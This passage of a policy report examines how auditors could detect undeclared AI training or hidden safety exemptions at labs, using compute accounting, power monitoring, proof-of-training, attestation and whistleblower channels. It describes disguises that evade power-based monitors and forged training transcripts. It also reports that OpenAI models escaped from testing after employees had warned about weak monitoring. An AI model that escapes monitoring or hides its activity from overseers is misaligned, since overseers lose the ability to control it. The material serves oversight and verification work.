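The same records can help an auditor find a project that nobody declared. In compute accounting, the auditor estimates how much work the lab's chips did and compares this with the total for all declared jobs. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for cloud customers that also works for a lab:

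operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds in use

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Suppose a lab runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and averages 40% utilisation:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

If the declared jobs add up to 2.9 × 10^26, about 2 × 10^25 operations are unexplained. That is the work of nearly 6,800 chips over the 90 days, and a fifth of the training compute at which California's main duties can begin. It would be enough for a substantial training run, perhaps of a model the lab had secretly exempted from its safety tests.

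There might also be an innocent explanation, because the estimate is very sensitive to utilisation. If the chips averaged 37.3% instead of 40%, nothing would be missing. According to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. They know of no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation, even from physical measurements.

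Counting hours is easier. The lab's 100,000 chips were available for 216 million chip-hours, and the auditor can ask which job each chip was assigned to in each hour. A lab could still hide a project inside a declared job by exaggerating how many hours the job needed. To detect this, Baker and colleagues suggest estimating how long the job would take if run efficiently. The lab would need to explain a job that took much longer.

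Compute accounting can reveal a hidden project, but a single favoured user uses far too little compute for it to detect. Suppose the biotechnology company from the earlier example generates a billion tokens, enough to fill several thousand books, with a model that has 100 billion active parameters (the weights the model uses for each token). Each active parameter needs about two operations per token, so the company uses about 2 × 10^20 operations. This is less than a millionth of the lab's total, and the unexplained gap could include the usage of 100,000 such customers.

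### Borrowing from arms control

Most research on verifying compute is meant for governments that don't trust each other. Baker and colleagues consider agreements on AI projects that use thousands of chips for months. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared work matches the operator's description and follows the rules, then rule out undeclared work in known or hidden data centres.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks, each of which could in principle be enough if the others failed. The technical layers use security features inside the chips, devices that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The others rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think operators could probably circumvent the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower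 programmes and interviews could start much sooner.

A regulator could use the same technical methods on a lab, with a law or contract in place of a treaty.

| Method | What it could prove | Main cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory and power records | How many chips a known site has and roughly when they were busy | Inspections and meters | Basic versions possible now; recognising training from power is experimental |
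| Re-running parts of a training run | That a declared run produced a declared model | Trusted chips and stored training records | Limited experiments |
| Re-running parts of an answer's computation | That an answer came from a declared model | A trusted copy of the model | Software exists |
| Copying data between chips | What a cluster was working on | New or modified hardware | Largely undeveloped |
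| Remote attestation | Which software a machine was running | Secure chips, possibly replacing existing ones | Limited versions exist, with doubtful security |

Baker and colleagues estimate that each device recording the data sent between chips would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so it could keep only a sample. Nobody has yet worked out how to prove from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared work.

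### Chip inventories and power meters

The simplest check is an inventory. The auditor compares the lab's list of chips with purchase invoices, then visits the data centre and inspects a random sample. Power records show when the chips were busy, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that power alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. An AI lab would have trouble justifying a large climate simulation, so distinguishing training from inference (running a finished model to answer requests) is more important.

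In a large training run, the chips draw a lot of power while they calculate together, then less while they exchange results, and the cycle repeats about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks this cycle as it speeds up and slows down. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false alarm rate. It needs only two power readings a second.

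They also simulated eight ways to disguise training. The most effective hid it from up to 73% of five-minute checks, but a full day of monitoring caught at least 87% of those runs. In small-scale training, this disguise required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. A lab trying to beat its competitors might not think the extra compute worthwhile. However, nobody has tried the method on a real data centre's power supply.

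*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested real hardware, but only one chip and a very small model. Kimpson recorded the chip's electric current while it was idle or doing inference, and a program then flagged any current that looked different. The program detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If that rate held for 100,000 chips monitored separately, there would be more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so an auditor would probably have to look for groups of chips that raised alarms together.

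The program also depends on a complete and honest recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor raised alarms almost constantly while the chip was idle, so an auditor would notice the mistake. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and raise no alarm. The auditor can test the monitor by running known training workloads, but Kimpson found that this doesn't expose every corrupted recording.

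*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested whether operators could fool programs that classify a chip's work. Kimpson describes two studies from 2026 that have now tried. The program in each study was right about 97% or 98% of the time on ordinary work, but some disguises reduced detection to less than half. Adding a second test to one of the programs brought detection back to at least 98%.

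These methods would be most useful at a data centre that a lab has declared for inference only. At a site where the lab openly trains models, detecting training proves very little, because the auditor needs to know which model the lab is training and whether the lab has exempted that model from a rule.

### Re-running parts of a training run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to find out. (Chinchilla is an AI model.) It works roughly like this:

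1. Each chip occasionally records a snapshot of the model weights in its memory.
2. The lab keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and the checkpoints.
3. An inspector picks chips at random and collects fingerprints of their snapshots.
4. For each snapshot, the lab must produce a transcript that explains it.
5. The inspector and the lab securely check that training according to the transcript would have produced that snapshot.

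The inspector doesn't need to visit many chips. If the undeclared project in the earlier example occupied 6,800 of the lab's 100,000 chips, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them about 97% of the time. The lab would then have a snapshot it couldn't explain, provided the chip had recorded one and nobody had tampered with it.

Repeating a whole training run would be extremely expensive, so the inspector starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the result with the checkpoint the lab saved. Small differences are normal, because even identical chips don't always produce identical results. The cost depends mostly on how many of these segments the inspector repeats.

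A dishonest lab might invent a training transcript that leads to the right weights but leaves out some of the data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents two ways to make this harder. The lab commits in advance to a random number used in training, so it can't choose a convenient one afterwards. The inspector also checks whether each checkpoint does better on the data that supposedly came just before it, because models temporarily do unusually well on data they have just seen. If a checkpoint does no better on that data, the transcript is probably false. In the paper's experiments, these checks caught every attack known from earlier research on proofs of training.

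An auditor may be able to find secret loyalties by inspecting a model's training data, but not if the lab hands over a cleaned copy. A proof of training data would help show that the copy is genuine. It could also reveal that a lab had exempted one model from a promise to filter dangerous biology out of its training data.

Baker and colleagues warn that researchers have tested these methods very little and that new attacks are possible. The methods are also poorly suited to some kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own training material as it learns, so the lab can't fix the order of the data beforehand. This gap is serious because labs now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

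### Checking which model wrote an answer

Inference is easier to repeat than training. The statistical tests in the previous section need many answers to allow for random word choices. If the auditor knows the random number behind those choices (the "seed") and has a trusted copy of the model, the answers can vary much less.

*DiFR* (2025) describes a method that compares the tokens a customer received with what the trusted copy predicts from the same seed. Given 300 tokens from a model quantised to four bits per weight and 300 from the genuine one, it would rank the quantised model as more suspicious over 99.9% of the time. The method costs the provider nothing extra, since the answers are the evidence, but someone has to pay to run the trusted copy. Free software for the method is available.

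Like the earlier methods for checking stored answers, this could reveal that the biotechnology company had received a less guarded model, but not that its classifiers were switched off. However, many classifiers are AI models, so a lab could record their results and let the auditor recompute a sample in the same way. This would catch invented results, but the auditor would have nothing to recompute for requests that nobody logged.

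### Remote attestation

In remote attestation, a machine's hardware produces a signed statement about which software it is running. A typical check has four steps:

1. When the machine starts, a feature called secure boot allows only approved system software to load. The hardware records a fingerprint of that software.
2. The auditor sends the machine a new random number.
3. The hardware signs the fingerprint and the random number with a secret key stored inside it.
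4. The auditor verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a version the auditor has inspected.

The random number prevents the lab from sending an old statement from a time when the machine was running the right software.

If an engineer writes an exemption for the biotechnology company into the inspected code, the fingerprint changes. But if the exemption is an account setting, like FTX's "allow negative", the code and its fingerprint could stay the same, so the approved software would also have to record which settings applied to each request.

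Baker and colleagues suggest that chips could sign a certificate for each piece of work, showing which model produced which output, and keep a count that the lab can't reset. If every session received a certificate and the count reached 10 million, but the lab handed over only 9,999,800 certificates, the auditor would know that 200 were missing. Compute accounting could never detect so few sessions. Baker and colleagues think features inside the chips, or devices that copy the data between them, might make it possible to verify even small uses of a frontier model.

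The count covers only machines that run the approved software. A lab could serve the biotechnology company from a machine outside the system, and a single server among 100,000 chips would draw less power than a power meter's margin of error. The auditor would need an inventory of every machine able to run the model.

Limited forms of this technology already exist, and the UK AI Security Institute has used some in a pilot to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But the security record is poor. Baker and colleagues report that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the technology. A lab that wanted to cheat might also have the machines in its own building, where its engineers could tamper with them.

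Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw in a chip after selling it. Replacing 4 million H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, at about $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current AI chips, or in the next generation, will be robust enough. For now, attestation is probably good enough to catch careless changes, but not to clear a lab with the skill and motive to forge the evidence.

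### Undeclared sites and rented chips

All of these methods can fail if the lab uses chips that the auditor doesn't know about. Shavit wanted governments to track AI chips from the factory onwards, but acknowledged that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands without the necessary security features, and that governments might not be able to find them all.

Hiding a data centre is probably harder for a company than for a state. At $30,000 each, the 6,800 chips in the example would cost about $200 million, before buildings and electricity. A financial auditor should notice a purchase that large, and the suppliers and builders would know about it too.

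Rented chips are easier to hide. A lab could rent them from several cloud providers, or through a friendly company, and leave them out of the inventory. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes auditing the cloud providers' allocation logs, bills and usage data to calculate how much compute each customer received. The providers would probably need to share information, because a customer can divide its work among them. They would also need to know who really owns each customer, much as banks do, or they might not connect the friendly company with the lab.

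A cloud provider's records can be especially useful because the lab doesn't control them, just as Barings didn't control the records of the Singapore exchange. This advantage doesn't apply to Google, which rents out computing power and develops its own frontier models.

### Trade secrets and trust in the chip maker

Labs have good reason to worry about handing over training transcripts, since a thief could use the data, settings and checkpoints to copy a model. A competitor could learn what a lab is working on even from a breakdown of its compute by project.

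Baker and colleagues propose that auditors analyse such records on a small cluster that both sides guard. The auditor supplies and secures the machines, while the lab controls what information leaves the cluster, perhaps only a "pass" or "fail". This would work well for a precise question, such as whether a declared training run used the declared data. It is less suited to investigating an exemption, because an investigator who finds something odd needs to ask who approved it and who benefited. Letting people explore the records freely would make it much harder to protect the lab's secrets.

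Attestation also requires trust in the company that made the chip, because a maker that colluded with a lab could build in a way to sign false statements. This is a major obstacle to an agreement between the United States and China, where each side might suspect the other's manufacturers. The problem is smaller when a regulator checks a lab that buys its chips from an unrelated company. But Google designs many of its own AI chips, so an auditor checking Google might have to trust chips that Google designed.

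Separate power sensors avoid this problem because they don't rely on anything inside the chip. Baker and colleagues also think engineers could add them to existing data centres and design them primarily for security. But a lab could pass every power check and still have a favoured customer, because that customer's use would be far too small for the sensors to detect.

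## Whistleblowers and the channels open to them

The engineer who switched off the classifiers for the biotechnology company would remember doing so, even though a power meter would not detect the company's requests. People have to request a hidden exemption, put it into effect, and usually keep it working when the lab updates its software. Colleagues who review changes to account settings might also discover it, as might monitoring staff who see no classifier results for one customer. The biotechnology company's employees might notice that the model answers questions it refuses elsewhere.

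Suppose each person who knows about an exemption has a 5% chance of reporting it in a given year, whatever the others do. If three people know, the chance that at least one reports it is about 14%. If 30 people know, it is about 79%. The 5% is invented, and real colleagues influence each other. Still, insiders are probably much more likely to expose a major model's exemption from testing than a setting on one account, because more of them would know about it.

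### Who exposes corporate fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examines 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. The researchers searched roughly 800 news articles per case to find out who first brought the fraud to light. Employees did so in 17% of cases, industry regulators and the media in 13% each, auditors in 10% and the SEC in 7%.

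The researchers may have undercounted employee whistleblowers, because they couldn't always tell whether an employee had secretly tipped off a journalist. They also credited only whoever started the exposure. For Enron, that was the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called the Enron whistleblower.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, reports a higher figure in *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026). It analysed 2,402 cases that investigators worked on between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of the cases, and 55% of the tips came from employees, so employees' tips exposed roughly a quarter of all cases. Customers supplied 21% of the tips and vendors 11%. External audits exposed only 2% of cases.

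The lower figure is probably a better guide to AI labs. Most of ACFE's cases involve theft from an employer or misuse of its property, which managers usually want to hear about. Dyck and colleagues studied companies accused of misleading investors, where managers often had reason to keep the matter quiet. A hidden exemption is more like the cases in their study because the people in charge granted it. ACFE also found that frauds by owners and executives typically lasted 23 months, compared with 8 months for frauds by ordinary employees.

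Neither study measures hidden exemptions directly. Dyck and colleagues even left out cases about mutual fund timing, such as the arrangements Canary made.

Money seems to have encouraged whistleblowers more than legal protection did. Under the False Claims Act, a US law on fraud against the government, a whistleblower can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the protections Congress introduced after the Enron scandal had any effect. In 82% of cases where an employee came forward by name, the employee alleged that the company had retaliated, such as by dismissing them or significantly changing their job.

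### Frauds that nobody found

These percentages cover only detected frauds. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023), the same researchers estimated how many went undetected. When Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed, new auditors, journalists and investors examined its other clients unusually closely. The researchers assumed that these companies had been no more likely to commit fraud than other auditors' clients, then compared how often existing frauds were detected in the two groups.

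If frauds emerge three times as often under close scrutiny, ordinary scrutiny catches at most a third of them. The best estimate of the share caught was 33% (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%). The true share could be lower, since some of Andersen's former clients may have kept their frauds hidden even under close scrutiny.

Combined with the 17% from the earlier study, this suggests that employees expose only about 6% of frauds at large companies. The calculation is rough, because the two studies measure fraud differently. It also can't show how many employees knew about the remaining frauds, or whether any tried to report them.

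### Where an employee can take a report

An employee's protection depends on who receives the report and which kind of rule the lab has broken.

| Recipient | Protection from retaliation | Does a breach of a voluntary framework qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's hotline or compliance team | In California, for suspected violations of law; otherwise mainly the lab's own promise | Yes at OpenAI and Anthropic |
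| The lab's board | Similar, though directors often hear about reports second-hand | Yes, if staff pass the report on |
| California's attorney general or a federal authority | Yes for employees, no for contractors | Only if it also involves a violation of law or a catastrophic danger |
| National or EU authorities in Europe | Yes, including for contractors and former staff | Only if it may also breach EU law |
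| Outside evaluators | None under SB 53 | They can examine it if their agreement with the lab allows |
| The press | None under SB 53; limited in the EU | Journalists can report it, but the source may be unprotected |

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. According to LawAI's legal analysis *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee can therefore report a breach to the state attorney general and be protected from retaliation. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the lab broke the rule, not proof.

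That protection may not cover reports of an exemption from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, because those labs use other documents to comply with the act. But if the lab claimed to screen all traffic for help with biological weapons while exempting the biotechnology company, the employee could probably report the claim as a violation of the act's ban on misleading statements.

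Employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents can also report a danger when nobody has broken a law. The danger must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A critic quoted in San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* complained that legislators had "winnowed" the protections down to certain people and certain threats. That fairly describes the rule on reporting dangers, but is less true of the rule on reporting violations, which LawAI thinks covers every employee.

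The lack of protection for contractors is a bigger gap. Labs often hire contractors to test models, but the California Assembly lists their removal from the whistleblower protections among the amendments to the bill. Some of the roughly 50,000 contractors who used Anthropic's models with the classifiers off might have noticed that something was missing, but the act wouldn't protect people in their position if they reported it.

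According to LawAI, California's labour commissioner can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, a small sum for a large lab. A lawsuit is a greater threat because once an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

EU law covers more people. The EU's whistleblower directive, as summarised in an appendix to OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), protects contractors, suppliers, shareholders, job applicants and former employees as well as current staff. They can report suspected breaches of EU law to national or EU authorities, and the AI Office has run its own confidential reporting channel since November 2025. An exemption from a lab's framework might well count as a breach of EU law if the lab uses that framework to show compliance with the AI Act, but probably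 not if the framework is purely voluntary.

The United States has no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that the bill would cover contractors and former employees, and that whistleblowers would need to act in good faith but wouldn't have to prove that anyone had broken the law. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, according to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which listed the bill as still in committee in June 2026. Reporting a hidden exemption would be protected only if the exemption amounted to a "security vulnerability" or a "violation" as the bill defines them.

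### Hotlines and boards

OpenAI goes further than the law in one useful respect by listing "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" among the concerns that staff can raise under its policy. Staff can report anonymously through the Integrity Line, which the compliance team manages, and contractors can use the policy too. OpenAI also promises that staff can go to outside authorities without telling the company first.

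OpenAI treats safety concerns differently from misconduct. It investigates misconduct, which includes intentional violations of its AI policies. For a safety concern, the compliance team considers whether the right people made the decision with enough information, which OpenAI says is not a formal investigation. An exemption approved by the chief executive might pass that check because someone senior had approved it, so an employee would do better to report it as an intentional violation.

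AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, compared the labs in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). It judged OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any frontier lab had published, but found no separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders and no information about appeals. Anthropic had published a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. As of January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published no whistleblowing policy.

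SB 53 requires large developers to give certain safety staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and to share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. The company doesn't have to share a report with an officer accused in it, but the act doesn't expressly forbid doing so. If the chief executive in the example saw the engineer's report, even with no name on it, they could easily identify the few people who knew about the setting.

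### Evaluators and journalists

SB 53 protects employees who report to certain officials and managers, but not those who report to evaluators or journalists, even though an evaluator may understand the technical evidence better than a state lawyer would. OpenAI also restricts some conversations between its staff and evaluators.

A journalist can publish a story even if the lab has broken no law, as with the Facebook documents. But OpenAI counts leaking confidential information to the media as misconduct, and the EU directive protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public, a failure by the authorities to act in time, or a reasonable fear that someone would destroy the evidence.

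Journalists also tend to pursue big stories. In the study of 216 frauds, the media's share of exposures rose from 13% to 24% when the researchers gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements. A newspaper might have little interest in one customer's missing classifiers unless the customer was well known or had done something dangerous.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

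In late September 2026, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before OpenAI's models escaped from testing. The employees worried that the company wasn't appropriately monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives told them the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so OpenAI could release the models on time. According to an automated summary published with the article, OpenAI responded that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported issues.

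The newspaper had seen some of the messages, so the warnings are well supported. No published rule is known to have required monitoring during these tests. If one had, the executives' answer would look a lot like an exemption for models with a launch date, and the emails would help prove who granted it. The two employees warned the right people, but it made no apparent difference, which can happen when an internal channel delivers a report to an executive who has already decided what to do.

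### Three dismissals

Days later OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who then urged the company to honour its pledge on evaluators. The dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026). Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face breach.

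OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They dispute this and don't believe they "engaged with external parties outside the mandates of our jobs". Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email because of an IT error at OpenAI and reported it within minutes. Huo (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that the researchers think OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, which the company denies.

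Koch helps to run AIWI and wrote the article with two other critics of OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral account. But the public evidence doesn't settle the dispute in OpenAI's favour either. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, whatever their views on safety, but it can also use a rarely enforced confidentiality rule to get rid of a critic. To tell which happened here, an investigator would need to know exactly what the researchers did with the information, what their jobs allowed, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who did the same.

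None of the three seems to have been reporting a hidden exemption, but an OpenAI engineer who knows about one may now be more reluctant to mention it to an evaluator. At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is slightly overstated, because Hugging Face announced the July attack before OpenAI did. The conclusion is closer to true for exemptions, which may have no victim who could announce them.

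### Why people who know might not report

Knowledge of an exemption may be so divided that nobody knows enough to be suspicious. The engineer might believe the biotechnology company is a vetted partner. A lawyer might know that the chief executive owns part of the company but never see its account settings. The LedgerX staff who reportedly noticed Alameda's special treatment in FTX's code may not have understood what it allowed.

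Employees also have a lot to lose. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". OpenAI (2026) now says its confidentiality agreements protect trade secrets but don't override the right to make protected disclosures, a distinction few engineers would want to test without a lawyer.

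Some reports will be wrong. If 200 vetted partners and one favoured company have their classifiers turned off, an engineer who comes across one of these accounts at random has a 1 in 201 chance of having found the hidden exemption. Someone with access to the register of partners could correct most such mistakes in minutes, but a journalist without it might publish an accusation against a legitimate customer. Insiders can use AIWI's service to question independent experts anonymously, without revealing confidential information, before they decide whether to report anything.

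Labs' legitimate secrets needn't prevent a report, because an investigator can usually start with just the account number, the date and the published rule. Government work is still a difficult case. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so an employee who reported an exemption granted to such an agency might have less protection.

### A named outside recipient

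A lab could make reporting easier by naming someone outside the company staff can contact without telling their managers. California's attorney general already fills part of this role, but LawAI points out that the office has no clear mandate to act unless someone has broken the law, and that it needs access to specialised expertise. Someone appointed by the lab could also accept reports from contractors and reports about voluntary frameworks.

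The recipient would need the right to check account settings and the register of exceptions directly. Otherwise, the recipient could only pass the engineer's question back to the lab, much as SIMEX did when it wrote to Barings. The chief executive shouldn't be able to dismiss the recipient or cut their pay. The lab should also put its promise not to retaliate in employment contracts, because AIWI warns that employees may be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in a policy.

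Rewards might persuade more people to come forward, as they seem to have done in healthcare. But SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000, far less than the equity Kokotajlo risked. A reward of that size could encourage junior staff or contractors, though it would probably also attract more mistaken reports. Senior employees would need a much larger reward, or an assurance that they could keep their equity.

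### A yearly signed statement

A lab could also ask responsible staff to sign a yearly statement that they know of no exemption missing from its confidential list. Executives should sign, as should everyone who can change safeguard settings, approve exceptions or control monitoring, testing and compute. They would have to see the relevant part of the list, because otherwise they could hardly tell whether an exemption was missing. The statement should describe an exemption in plain terms, such as "any account, model or project that we have excused from a published safety rule", so that nobody can sign it by relying on a private definition.

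The engineer in the example would then have to report the biotechnology company's account, refuse to sign, or lie in writing. That is harder than not mentioning it. An engineer who had assumed the company was a vetted partner would see that it wasn't on the list and might ask why. If the signed statements went straight to the outside recipient, the chief executive couldn't quietly discard one with an awkward answer.

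Nobody seems to have tested this at an AI lab. The nearest common practice is for managers to certify their company's financial statements, and ACFE found that 69% of the defrauded organisations in its US and Canadian cases had this control. Certification doesn't prevent all fraud, but we can't tell from this figure how many frauds it prevented, because the sample includes only organisations where fraud occurred.

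People may sign without reading, especially if the statement arrives with a dozen other annual forms. Dishonest executives may knowingly sign a false statement, and could pressure the engineer to do the same. An employee who has signed one false statement has a reason to stay silent the following year. The lab should therefore let employees correct an earlier statement without punishment if they do so before anyone else discovers the exemption. It should also publish how many people it asked to sign and how many refused or listed an exception, so that outsiders can ask about even one missing signature.
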